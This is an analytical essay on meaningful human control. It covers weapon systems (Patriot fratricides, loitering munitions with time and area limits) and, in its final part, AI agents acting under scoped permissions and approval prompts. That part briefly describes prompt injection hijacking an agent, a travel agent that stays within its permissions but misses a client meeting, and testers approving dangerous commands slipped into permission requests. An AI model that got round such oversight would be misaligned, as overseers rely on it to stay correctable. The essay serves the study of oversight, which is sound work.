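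In the first case, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, and the British board of inquiry thought this was most likely due to a power failure in the jet's equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board found that the software's criteria were too general because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The crew had been trained mainly to recognize threats rather than to spot false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the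 jet as its flight path changed.

The crew had the means to intervene, since they could have held their fire, but they lacked the time and awareness that the ICRC also considers necessary. In the second accident, the system misidentified the Navy jet as a ballistic missile.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and noted that operators learned to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for, but Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control.

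These findings do not show that limits would have worked better. The criteria for recognizing a missile are a target profile, which is a limit set in advance, and the board blamed them for being too broad. The Tornado's crew died both because that limit was wrong and because the people who could have corrected it had little basis for doing so.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts used public sources to catalogue the automated features of more than two dozen air-defence systems, and studied accidents including those with the Patriot. They argued that decades of automation had reduced many operators to a minimal role in specific decisions to fire. Operators often did not understand how the system reached its output, did not know enough about the situation, or had too little time to question what they saw. Bode and Watts concluded that existing practice had lowered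 expectations of what human control involves, even though governments often cite air defence as an example of acceptable autonomy.

Studying air defence accidents is a good way to learn how supervision fails, but it cannot establish how often supervision succeeds. Accidents attract inquiries, while an operator who cancels a mistaken attack may leave no public record. Air defence is also unusually hard to supervise, whereas a person watching a weapon search slowly for vehicles may have several minutes to think.

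Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, distinguished five levels of human control in work published from 2014:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software suggests a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
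5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey warned of automation bias at the third level, and thought a short time to veto would make it worse at the fourth. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide, whichever of these levels best describes their role.

A loitering munition without a communications link is at the fifth level, whatever its limits. The scale is based on who selects the target and who decides to attack, so it puts a weapon that hunts warships on an empty sea for ten minutes at the same level as one that patrols a town all day. It would rank both below a system whose overworked operator approves every strike without looking closely. That ranking makes sense as a measure of whether anyone judges the individual target, but it could easily be wrong as a measure of danger to civilians.

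### What a timer can and cannot do in a supervisor's place

A limit can reliably replace one part of a supervisor's work, which is to stop a mission from running too long. A well-tested timer may do this better than a person because it does not depend on a radio link or on an operator staying awake through a nine-hour flight.

Engineers could also tie the timer to supervision by giving the weapon permission to strike for only five minutes at a time, with an operator renewing it after checking the area. A few seconds of jamming would not end the attack, but a longer interruption would. A drawback is that an enemy could stop the weapon by jamming the link for five minutes. In the example of the munition that loses its link with 50 minutes left, the chance that something important changes before the weapon stops would fall from 34% to at most 4%. This calculation uses the table's rate of change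 and assumes that the operator checks the area before each renewal.

Between renewals, the timer still measures only how long ago somebody checked the area, not what has changed there since. Sensors can detect some changes that planners anticipated, such as tanks leaving their formation. A person watching might also recognize a change that planners hadn't anticipated, for example that the people gathering beside a radar are villagers collecting water from a well nobody mentioned during planning.

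How much losing the link matters therefore depends on what a supervisor could have seen and done. A gun crew with four seconds to react to an incoming missile loses little if nobody can intervene, provided its limits were sound. But if a munition searches near a town for an hour, and its crew has clear video and time to call off a strike, losing the link removes the crew's only way to respond to things it did not foresee. Shortening the search only partly reduces that problem.

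## What makes control meaningful: philosophical accounts applied to limits set in advance

Whether a crew that can no longer respond to events still controls its weapon depends on what control requires. Researchers have proposed several sets of conditions since Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Applying them to two cases with identical limits helps show how much the limits achieve by themselves.

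### One munition in two places

Suppose a munition homes in on the signal of one type of enemy air-defence radar, which no civilian equipment resembles. Its crew lets it search 25 km² for 20 minutes, after which it disables itself. It has a single warhead, and nobody can contact it after launch. These limits are fairly tight. By comparison, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reports in *Killer Robots* (2007) that LOCAAS, a munition the US Air Force was then developing, was meant to search 33 square miles, or about 85 km².

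Over the open sea, the only such radars are on two enemy warships. The crew has checked that there are no other vessels in the area or within 10 km of it. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 9 km in 20 minutes, so no ship moving at that speed can reach the area before the search ends.

In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, the same area holds 250,000 people. A drone has photographed two of the radars, one in an empty freight yard and the other in the courtyard of an apartment block. The munition will dive on whichever radar transmits first. The commander could justify destroying the radar in the freight yard, but not the deaths that a strike on the courtyard would probably cause.

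### Knowing enough before launch, or being able to act afterwards

Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 began with two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. And someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not provide that control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, went on to propose four elements of control:

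- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They expect prediction to become harder with a larger area, a longer search and more complex surroundings. Of these, only the surroundings differ between the sea and the city. In both places, the crew knows what the munition can strike. At sea it also knows what will be nearby, but in the city it doesn't know which radar the munition will hit or who will be in the courtyard.

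Nobody can intervene in person in either case. Roff and Moyes accept that some systems act faster than people can, and they allow intervention by "another system, process, or human". The mechanism that disables the munition might count as such a process, but it would not stop the munition from diving on the courtyard in the fifth minute.

They describe the four elements as enhancing control and regard how much control is enough as a political decision. Their account therefore implies more control in the sea case than in the city case, but it does not establish whether either meets the standard.

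In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre instead examined how people control weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. They developed Scharre's earlier objection to the minimum standards that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed in May 2014. ICRAC wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre argued that if already accepted weapons fail a standard, that standard cannot show what is new about autonomy.

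They proposed three conditions instead: operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and the weapon must be designed and tested, and the operators properly trained, so that they can control it. On this view, a crew can have effective control over a weapon it cannot recall, because the crew understands how the weapon will behave and where it will not work well.

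The sea case meets these conditions if the munition is well tested and the crew is well trained. The city case fails the condition on information, because the crew knows that the munition may make a strike the crew could not justify. The same launch could meet this condition, even in a city, if the crew knew that every radar of this type stood on empty ground.

A weakness of this approach is that a standard based on existing practice can hardly show that the practice is flawed. Bode and Watts found that air-defence operators often understood little of what their systems were doing, so current practice may be a poor guide. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should shape expectations.

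The weapons in the survey are also weak precedents for the anti-radar munition, because a person had chosen the target in most of the examples, as with the homing torpedo, and a person supervised the defensive guns. CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank both men were writing for, told the CCW a month later that these concepts helped explain control over weapons "that are not autonomous". In a 2016 summary of a brief by Scharre and Sayler, CNAS added that a weapon free to select targets over a wide area using preprogrammed parameters raises new legal, ethical and safety questions.

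### Responding to the right reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, based their account of meaningful human control on the debate about free will. In that debate, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are morally responsible for an act if they have "guidance control" over it. This means that the process that led to the act responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help someone does not meet the first condition, and someone acting because of brainwashing does not meet the second.

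Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking.** The whole system of people and machines must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that affect those reasons.
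- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking requires that a system give correct results and that it would have behaved differently if the relevant facts had been different. One example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

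Over the city, the munition fails this test. It detects only the radar signal, so it would dive on the courtyard whether the residents were at home or away. The commander's most important reason for holding back has no effect on what it does. This is a failure of tracking even if the commander understands the munition perfectly and accepts responsibility for it.

A strict reading of the condition would rule out the sea launch too. If one of the warships surrendered but left its radar on, the munition would still strike it. The radar signal usually indicates a lawful target with no civilians nearby, much as snow usually indicated a wolf.

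But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system respond correctly in a sufficient range of circumstances, and they allow people to achieve control by arranging its surroundings. An automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane. The lane counts in the car's favour, while the snow counts against the classifier, arguably because somebody built the lane knowing what the car could not do, whereas the classifier seemed to work only because of how the photographs happened to be distributed. A naval commander who knows that the munition detects only a signal, and chooses a place where the signal is enough, is more like the person who built the lane.

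The tracing condition can fail when some people understand a weapon and others accept responsibility for it, but nobody does both. For example, programmers may understand the weapon's weaknesses but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. A time limit based on that overestimate would provide little control.

The account implies that a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, can still have meaningful human control, because the system is responding to that commander's reasons, even though they are bad ones. The account's authors accept this odd consequence. A commander who did not care about the apartment block would therefore control the munition over the city better than one who wanted to spare the building. Counting the reasons of lawmakers rather than those of the commander would avoid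 this result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, but do not say whose reasons count in every case.

### When time and area become a moral domain

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), a larger Delft team that included van den Hoven, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. *Meaningful human control* illustrates these properties with automated cars and hiring software, so applying them to a munition goes beyond the paper's examples.

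Their first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car is designed to work, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the moral question of where the system ought to work. For example, a hammer can injure a person but ought to be used only on nails.

The limits of 20 minutes and 25 km² specify when and where the munition can operate. They become part of a moral domain only if the commander also specifies what makes an attack there acceptable, for instance that no civilians are near any radar of this type. Geofencing software can keep a weapon inside a boundary on a map. The moral boundary is harder to enforce because people disagree about it and cannot fully measure it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not machines, to decide when a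 system should leave its domain, and to be able to decide against using it at all.

The second property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the task and its context. Designers of an automated car, for example, must decide whether it should represent only a pedestrian's position or also the pedestrian's age and intentions. The munition represents its surroundings only as radar signals and positions. That may be adequate at sea, but in the city it leaves out the people whose presence should determine whether to strike.

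The third property matters most for a weapon without a communications link. It requires that the people responsible have the ability and authority to influence the system throughout its operation, and to bring it back into its moral domain if necessary. Read literally, it rules out both launches. A more lenient reading could permit the launch at sea, because almost nothing that could happen there in 20 minutes would make it necessary to bring the munition back. That reading would still rule out the city launch, because residents could walk into the courtyard at any moment.

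Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also hold that people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Otherwise, they become scapegoats for things they could not have changed. On this principle, a crew could be fully responsible for the decision to launch but less responsible for what it could neither foresee nor stop afterwards.

The fourth property is an explicit link between what the machine does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. In both cases, a log of who approved the search area and what they knew at the time would help meet this condition. An investigator could use the log to identify who made the decision, but keeping it would not improve the decision itself.

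None of these works discusses the two launches, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their conditions.

| Account | Open sea | City | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Strong on information, doubtful on intervention | Weak on both | How well the crew can predict the effects, and whether an automatic cut-off counts as intervention |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | Not controlled | Whether the crew knows enough to ensure a lawful attack |
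| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled, if the commander understands the munition | Not controlled, if the relevant reasons include sparing the residents | Whether the system responds to the relevant reasons |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Doubtful | Not controlled | Whether people can act on their responsibility after launch |

All four accounts count against the city launch, as does the ICRC's requirement to judge every possible strike. The accounts disagree about the sea launch because only some of them require people to be able to act after launch. Their agreement about the city launch carries less weight because the Delft accounts share an author and a theory. Still, the comparison shows that two launches with the same limits on time and area can differ greatly in how much control people have.

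### Limiting outcomes and guiding which one occurs

Limits rule out some outcomes. The crew can be confident that the munition will not strike a radar 30 km away, or any radar an hour after launch. Guiding an outcome means determining, for a reason, which of the remaining possibilities occurs.

In the city, the limits have ruled out a huge number of strikes, but the choice the commander cares about most, between the freight yard and the courtyard, still depends on which enemy crew switches on its radar first.

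Limits set in advance are enough by themselves if the commander could justify every strike they still allow, in all circumstances that could reasonably arise during the search. This is nearly true at sea, because the commander could justify striking either warship in almost any circumstances. In the city, it is false whenever the apartment block is occupied. The munition would then have to choose its target according to whether the block was occupied, which it cannot do because it does not detect people.

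Control therefore does not always require guidance. A commander with good reason to strike either warship, and no reason to prefer one, loses nothing by leaving the choice to chance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result and cannot blame the coin. It would be reasonable to toss a coin between the two warships but reckless to toss one between the freight yard and the courtyard, even though the commander would have limited the outcomes to two in both cases.

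This helps with an older dispute that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. O'Connell and Asaro insist that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda replies that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch, even if nobody takes part in the engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an act from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons, because commanders would have to assess so much at once: the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, the civilians who may be present, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether anyone could switch the weapon off. If the test of F and A(s) is right, Roorda's position is plausible for the warships, but the demand for a later decision is much stronger in the city.

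Tighter limits could replace guidance in this case. The crew could exclude a circle around the apartment block, leaving only the radar in the freight yard. If planners keep narrowing the limits in this way, they eventually choose the target themselves. They can also guide a weapon in advance by giving it conditions, such as attacking tanks only while the tanks stay in formation, but they have to think of the conditions first.

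Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, gives a reason to doubt that planners can foresee enough situations. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, she argues that military rules always require interpretation, unlike the rules that an algorithm follows. For example, an officer's order not to endanger civilians leaves a soldier to work out what counts as danger in a street the officer has never seen. This objection is strong in cities, where the possible situations are almost endless. It is weaker on the open sea, though a ship might still signal its surrender in a way nobody had planned for.

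In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook recommends a test for meaningful human control that also includes more than limits. Its criteria are time, geography and discernment. If time means the length of the search and geography means the size of the area, the two launches score equally on both, and only discernment can explain the difference between them.

### Can anyone fairly be held responsible?

A commander who does not control which radar the munition strikes may still be answerable for the strike. Sparrow asks whether holding the commander responsible would be fair. He claims that people may ethically fight a war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least that respect for an enemy requires.

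Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The machine made no error and had reasons for the attack. He considers three candidates for blame.

The programmers may have warned their customers that the system could attack the wrong targets. If the system also learns from experience, it will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow argues that people cannot hold the machine responsible unless they can punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable weapon has.

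That leaves the officer who ordered the machine into action. The usual reply to Sparrow is that this officer is responsible because he or she accepted the risk. Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer this answer and treat artillery the same way. Gunners know that a shell may fall off target, and the officer who ordered them to fire remains responsible if it does. The reply seems even stronger when the officer sets limits in advance. A commander who chooses limits of 20 minutes and 25 km² has also decided how large the risk may be.

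Sparrow argues that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control their decisions and who are too young to be fully responsible for them. Other philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Armies can close it by making the officer liable, but Sparrow thinks that would mean punishing people for things they could not control.

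Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracing with an example that also shows how liability differs from control. A drunk driver who causes a crash is responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. He did not control the car at the moment of the crash, and he is to blame partly for putting himself in that position. Similarly, the commander in the city is to blame for launching a munition that could strike the courtyard, but that blame does not show that the commander controlled which radar it struck.

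The law makes a similar distinction. Roff and Moyes explain that commanders can be liable for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates. Punishing a commander for the acts of people outside that control would be strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Strict liability might make commanders set limits more carefully, but it would give them no more influence over the munition after launch.

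Sparrow's argument does not apply directly to the anti-radar munition. He concedes that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The munition forms no beliefs or aims, and a commander can foresee both the strike on the warships and the strike on the courtyard. There might be no one to blame if a civilian died because of something nobody could have foreseen, but this is also true of an artillery shell.

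Sparrow's objection to anti-personnel mines is more relevant. He argues that when an army uses them, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who is killed, and that this shows a profound disrespect for the people who die. The residents of the apartment block could make the same complaint, since the decision was to destroy a radar somewhere in the district and nobody chose the one beside their homes. This is a reason to want guidance as well as limits, even where limits keep the expected number of deaths low.

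*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, argues that Sparrow's reasoning is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Even if that is correct, launching one over the city could still be wrong, because the objection to that launch depends on what the commander knows and what the munition can detect.

### Does "meaningful" hide the disagreement?

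Some skeptics object to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself, and so think the search for its conditions is misguided. Horowitz and Scharre warned that it could become an "empty platitude" if nobody defined it. They found that its supporters disagreed about its purpose. Some saw it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. Others wanted a separate requirement, which a weapon could fail even if its use was legal.

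*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* makes the broader criticism that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. It examines how armed forces operate and concludes that the concept is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" concede that its meaning is unsettled. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that even supporters disagree about what it requires. They treat it as a placeholder and try to give it ethical and legal content. Article 36 wrote in a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks that it had always presented the phrase as a way to structure debate. Roff and Moyes think critics pay too much attention to the word "meaningful", which only signals that governments still have to work out what kind of control is necessary.

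This defence is fair when the phrase begins a negotiation, but weak if governments adopt the phrase without defining it. Changing the wording does not solve the problem either. The CCW drafts used "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful", and governments still disagreed about whether a judgement before launch was enough.

Roff and Moyes have a better reply to skeptics who would simply require compliance with the law. They argue that legal terms are open to interpretation too, as the dispute over what counts as one attack shows. To stop states from stretching the term "attack", they would require human control over each attack and a human order before a weapon moves from one attack to the next. But they acknowledge that what counts as a single attack is unsettled, so states could stretch their requirement in the same way.

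The two launches suggest that the disagreement is narrower than the skeptics imply. People who rely on Horowitz and Scharre can object to the city launch, as can people who rely on Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. At sea, they may disagree about whether the crew must be able to stop a munition when every strike it could make seemed justified at launch. A treaty could settle that point by specifying where armed forces may use a weapon that nobody can stop.

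## What a person approves when giving an AI agent scoped permissions

Someone who hands a task to an AI agent can usually still stop the agent, unlike a crew that has fired a munition nobody can contact. But they have to notice a problem in time, and most people delegate a task so that they don't have to watch it. Their control then depends on what they saw when they approved the agent's permissions and on how much the agent decided afterwards.

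### From a request to a set of permissions

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating these permissions in three steps. The user writes in ordinary language what the agent may do. A language model translates this into formal rules that conventional software can enforce. The user then reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent read and write in the folders for "projectAlpha" but not in any financial folders. The model lists the project folders and adds a rule that denies access to one called "financials2023".

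Suppose the office manager uses such a system for her conference trip. She asks for flights and a hotel in Lisbon from 12 to 14 May within her $4,000 limit, and says the trip must not clash with her client meetings. The system turns this into five lines: one flight site, one hotel site, read-only access to her calendar, a $4,000 cap on a company card, and an expiry time of 6 p.m. on Friday. She finds nothing wrong with them and approves.

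In the scheme South and colleagues propose, the agent then receives a delegation token, a digital record signed by the user that websites can check before dealing with the agent. The token identifies the user and the agent, can state the limits of the agent's authority, and should include conditions such as an expiry time or a way to revoke it.

The agent gets to work, and by Wednesday morning it has booked the trip.

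| | What the manager saw and approved | What the agent decided later |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A cap of $4,000 | To spend $3,870 |
| Flights | One flight site | The airline, a long stopover and a fare with no refund |
| Hotel | One booking site | A hotel 40 minutes from the venue |
| Calendar | Permission to read it | That "call with Dana" was not a client meeting |
| Time | Expiry at 6 p.m. on Friday | To buy the tickets at two in the morning on Wednesday |

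The agent broke none of the rules, but Dana is a client, and the permissions the manager approved did not cover her own instruction about client meetings. Read-only access to the calendar prevents the agent from moving a meeting, but not from booking a flight that makes the manager miss one.

South and colleagues explain why this kind of instruction tends to get lost. They distinguish *resource scoping*, which limits the data, tools and accounts an agent can use, from *task scoping*, which limits what it may do with them. A system can list its resources, so conventional software can enforce resource limits reliably. Tasks are often too open-ended to define as a list of permitted operations. South and colleagues therefore treat task instructions as guidance for the agent and use resource limits as a safety net in case the agent is tricked or misunderstands the guidance.

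The permissions allow many different trips. If the flight site offers 40 flights each way with two fares for each, and the hotel site offers 30 hotels, the agent can put together 192,000 combinations. The cap rules out the expensive ones, but the manager approved the rest as a set without seeing any of them, and there were too many for her to look through.

How the system enforces a limit also matters. If the manager had typed her card number into the chat and told the agent to stay within budget, the cap would have depended on the agent following her instruction. An attacker might get around the cap with a prompt injection, which is text planted somewhere, such as on a web page, to hijack an agent that reads it. South and colleagues would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit.

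The user's review can fail. People may miss subtle errors in how their instructions were translated into rules, especially when the rules are long, and permissions can become outdated as circumstances change. For example, a rule that blocks only "financials2023" would not protect a budget that a colleague saves in one of the project folders a month later.

### Who is answerable and who is watching

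The best argument for this kind of delegation is that it supports accountability. A valid token lets a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that this person authorized what the agent is trying to do.

The law already has ways to hold people responsible for those who act for them. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business may be bound by its representative's actions if an outsider could reasonably believe the business had authorized them. South and colleagues point out that nobody knows how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents. A token would reduce the uncertainty because outsiders could check an agent's authority instead of judging by appearances.

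Air Canada denied liability for information its chatbot had given a customer. The airline lost the dispute because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. The company was responsible whether or not anyone there had approved the chatbot's answer or known about it.

Payment systems for agents also let people authorize a purchase without knowing exactly what it will be. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a shopper who is present signs a "cart mandate" for particular items at a particular price. A shopper who will be away signs an "intent mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can later buy something that meets them. For example, someone could sign one on Monday night for concert tickets that go on sale on Tuesday. Either mandate gives the seller and the bank evidence of what the shopper authorized, but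 only the cart mandate shows that the shopper knew exactly what the agent would buy.

The claims about oversight are harder to support. South and colleagues argue that their scheme helps keep humans involved because it makes clear when, how and under what conditions an agent has authority, so people can step in, check decisions and correct errors. The scheme does let the manager revoke the token to stop further purchases and check a log of what the agent has done. But she has to read the log in time, and revoking the token on Wednesday morning would not get her a refund on the ticket.

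South and colleagues recommend combining formal rules for common situations with requests for approval in rare or sensitive ones. For example, a system could ask the user about any resource that the rules neither allow nor forbid.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how people use its agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that users can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, but need to be "in a position to intervene when it matters." This is a reasonable standard, and it requires supervision while the agent works. A manager who approves a set of permissions and then goes to sleep does not meet it unless something will wake her when she needs to intervene.

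Alexandru Mateescu, a researcher at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, treats permission and oversight as separate requirements. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a workshop paper from September 2026, gives five conditions for legitimate delegation:

- the user has authorized it and can withdraw the authorization;
- the agent's authority has clear limits;
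- the user can work out what the agent did, and why;
- the user can interrupt, revise or refuse what it does;
- the user keeps the practical skills needed to supervise it.

The manager's approval satisfies the first two conditions, and a good log might satisfy the third. The fourth depends on whether she can act before the agent spends the money. The fifth depends on how years of delegating affect her judgment. Someone who has not booked a trip since 2026 may no longer notice that a 50-minute connection is too short. Mateescu derives these conditions from earlier research on delegation and automation and has not tested whether agents that meet them cause less harm.

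### Levels of autonomy and the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by which of five roles is left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it. A consultant lets the agent lead but gives it advice and feedback. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential that requires a person's consent. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence what the agent does.

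An approver in Feng and colleagues' sense answers requests *during* the task. The office manager gave the agent its permissions before the task began, and the agent then had no reason to contact her. She approved a scoped delegation, but her role while the agent worked was closer to what they call an observer. If the agent had needed her consent for any purchase above $200, she would have been an approver in their sense too.

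Feng and colleagues also distinguish "agency" from "autonomy", which people often confuse. Agency is an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on its tools. Autonomy is how far its designers intend it to work without its user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking for feedback is the opposite.

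Scoped permissions mostly restrict agency. Removing the travel agent's access to the hotel site or lowering its cap to $2,000 would limit the damage it could do, but would not involve the manager any more in its work. On this view, tight permissions may reduce the need for oversight, but they do not provide it. Feng and colleagues accept something like this for agents at the highest level of autonomy. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified if an agent works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

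They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. To find an agent's level, testers would have it attempt a task alone, then give it more and more human help until it succeeded. The test would measure how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much oversight its user needs. The travel agent, for example, completed its task without help.

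*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels in its method for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. It calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, take a harder line. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as users cede more control. They describe five levels of agent, based on which parts of a program the AI model controls. At the fourth level, people decide what functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. The travel agent fits this description. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code beyond any limits people have set. Mitchell and colleagues say nobody should build this kind of agent.

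Mitchell and colleagues are therefore not opposed to scoped permissions, which they treat as one safeguard among several. They favour partly autonomous systems with clear boundaries, provided that people can reliably override the systems and can verify that they stay within those boundaries. They worry that an agent could combine actions that each seem safe into something harmful, and that a badly specified guardrail could cause problems of its own. In their example, an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner could also empty the account. A spending cap addresses that danger well, but it would not stop the agent from leaking the owner's address.

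Mitchell and colleagues based their conclusions on published research, news reports and companies' descriptions of their products. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so their claim that risk rises with autonomy is a plausible judgement. In practice, whether an agent is at the fourth or fifth level also depends on its permissions. A coding agent that may run only a program's tests is at the fourth level. If its user lets it run any Python program without asking, it can write and run almost anything, and is arguably at the fifth.

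### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

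These duties would apply to an agent that screens job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the act, but not to the travel agent booking a conference trip. Suppose a personnel manager authorizes an agent to sort 500 applications by Friday and reject the weakest 400. She has limited its task, its numbers and its time, but her advance approval would not be enough by itself. Article 14 would still require a system that lets someone monitor the sorting, overturn a rejection and halt the process while the system is in use.

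Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, either. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The personnel manager could lawfully let the agent work through the job applications, as long as someone qualified could follow what it was doing and intervene.

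The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

Singapore's digital ministry announced guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Its four parts are assessing and bounding risks at the start, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched*, 2026). The second part includes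 defining checkpoints where a person must give approval. The authorities issued an updated version on 20 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

Although the framework is voluntary, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

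Neither the EU nor Singapore treats approval of a scope as sufficient. Singapore asks organisations to set limits first and, separately, to make people accountable, and limits are only one of the four parts of its advice. The EU's Article 14 instead focuses on what people can do while the system runs. It does not mention spending caps or lists of permitted tools, although a provider could argue that tight limits make lighter oversight proportionate.

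### What people do when software asks for approval

Both approaches let people approve individual actions, which helps only if they pay attention. Most of the available figures come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes software and can run commands on its user's computer. It used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

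A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. Researchers would have to show users a dangerous request to find out whether they notice it.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

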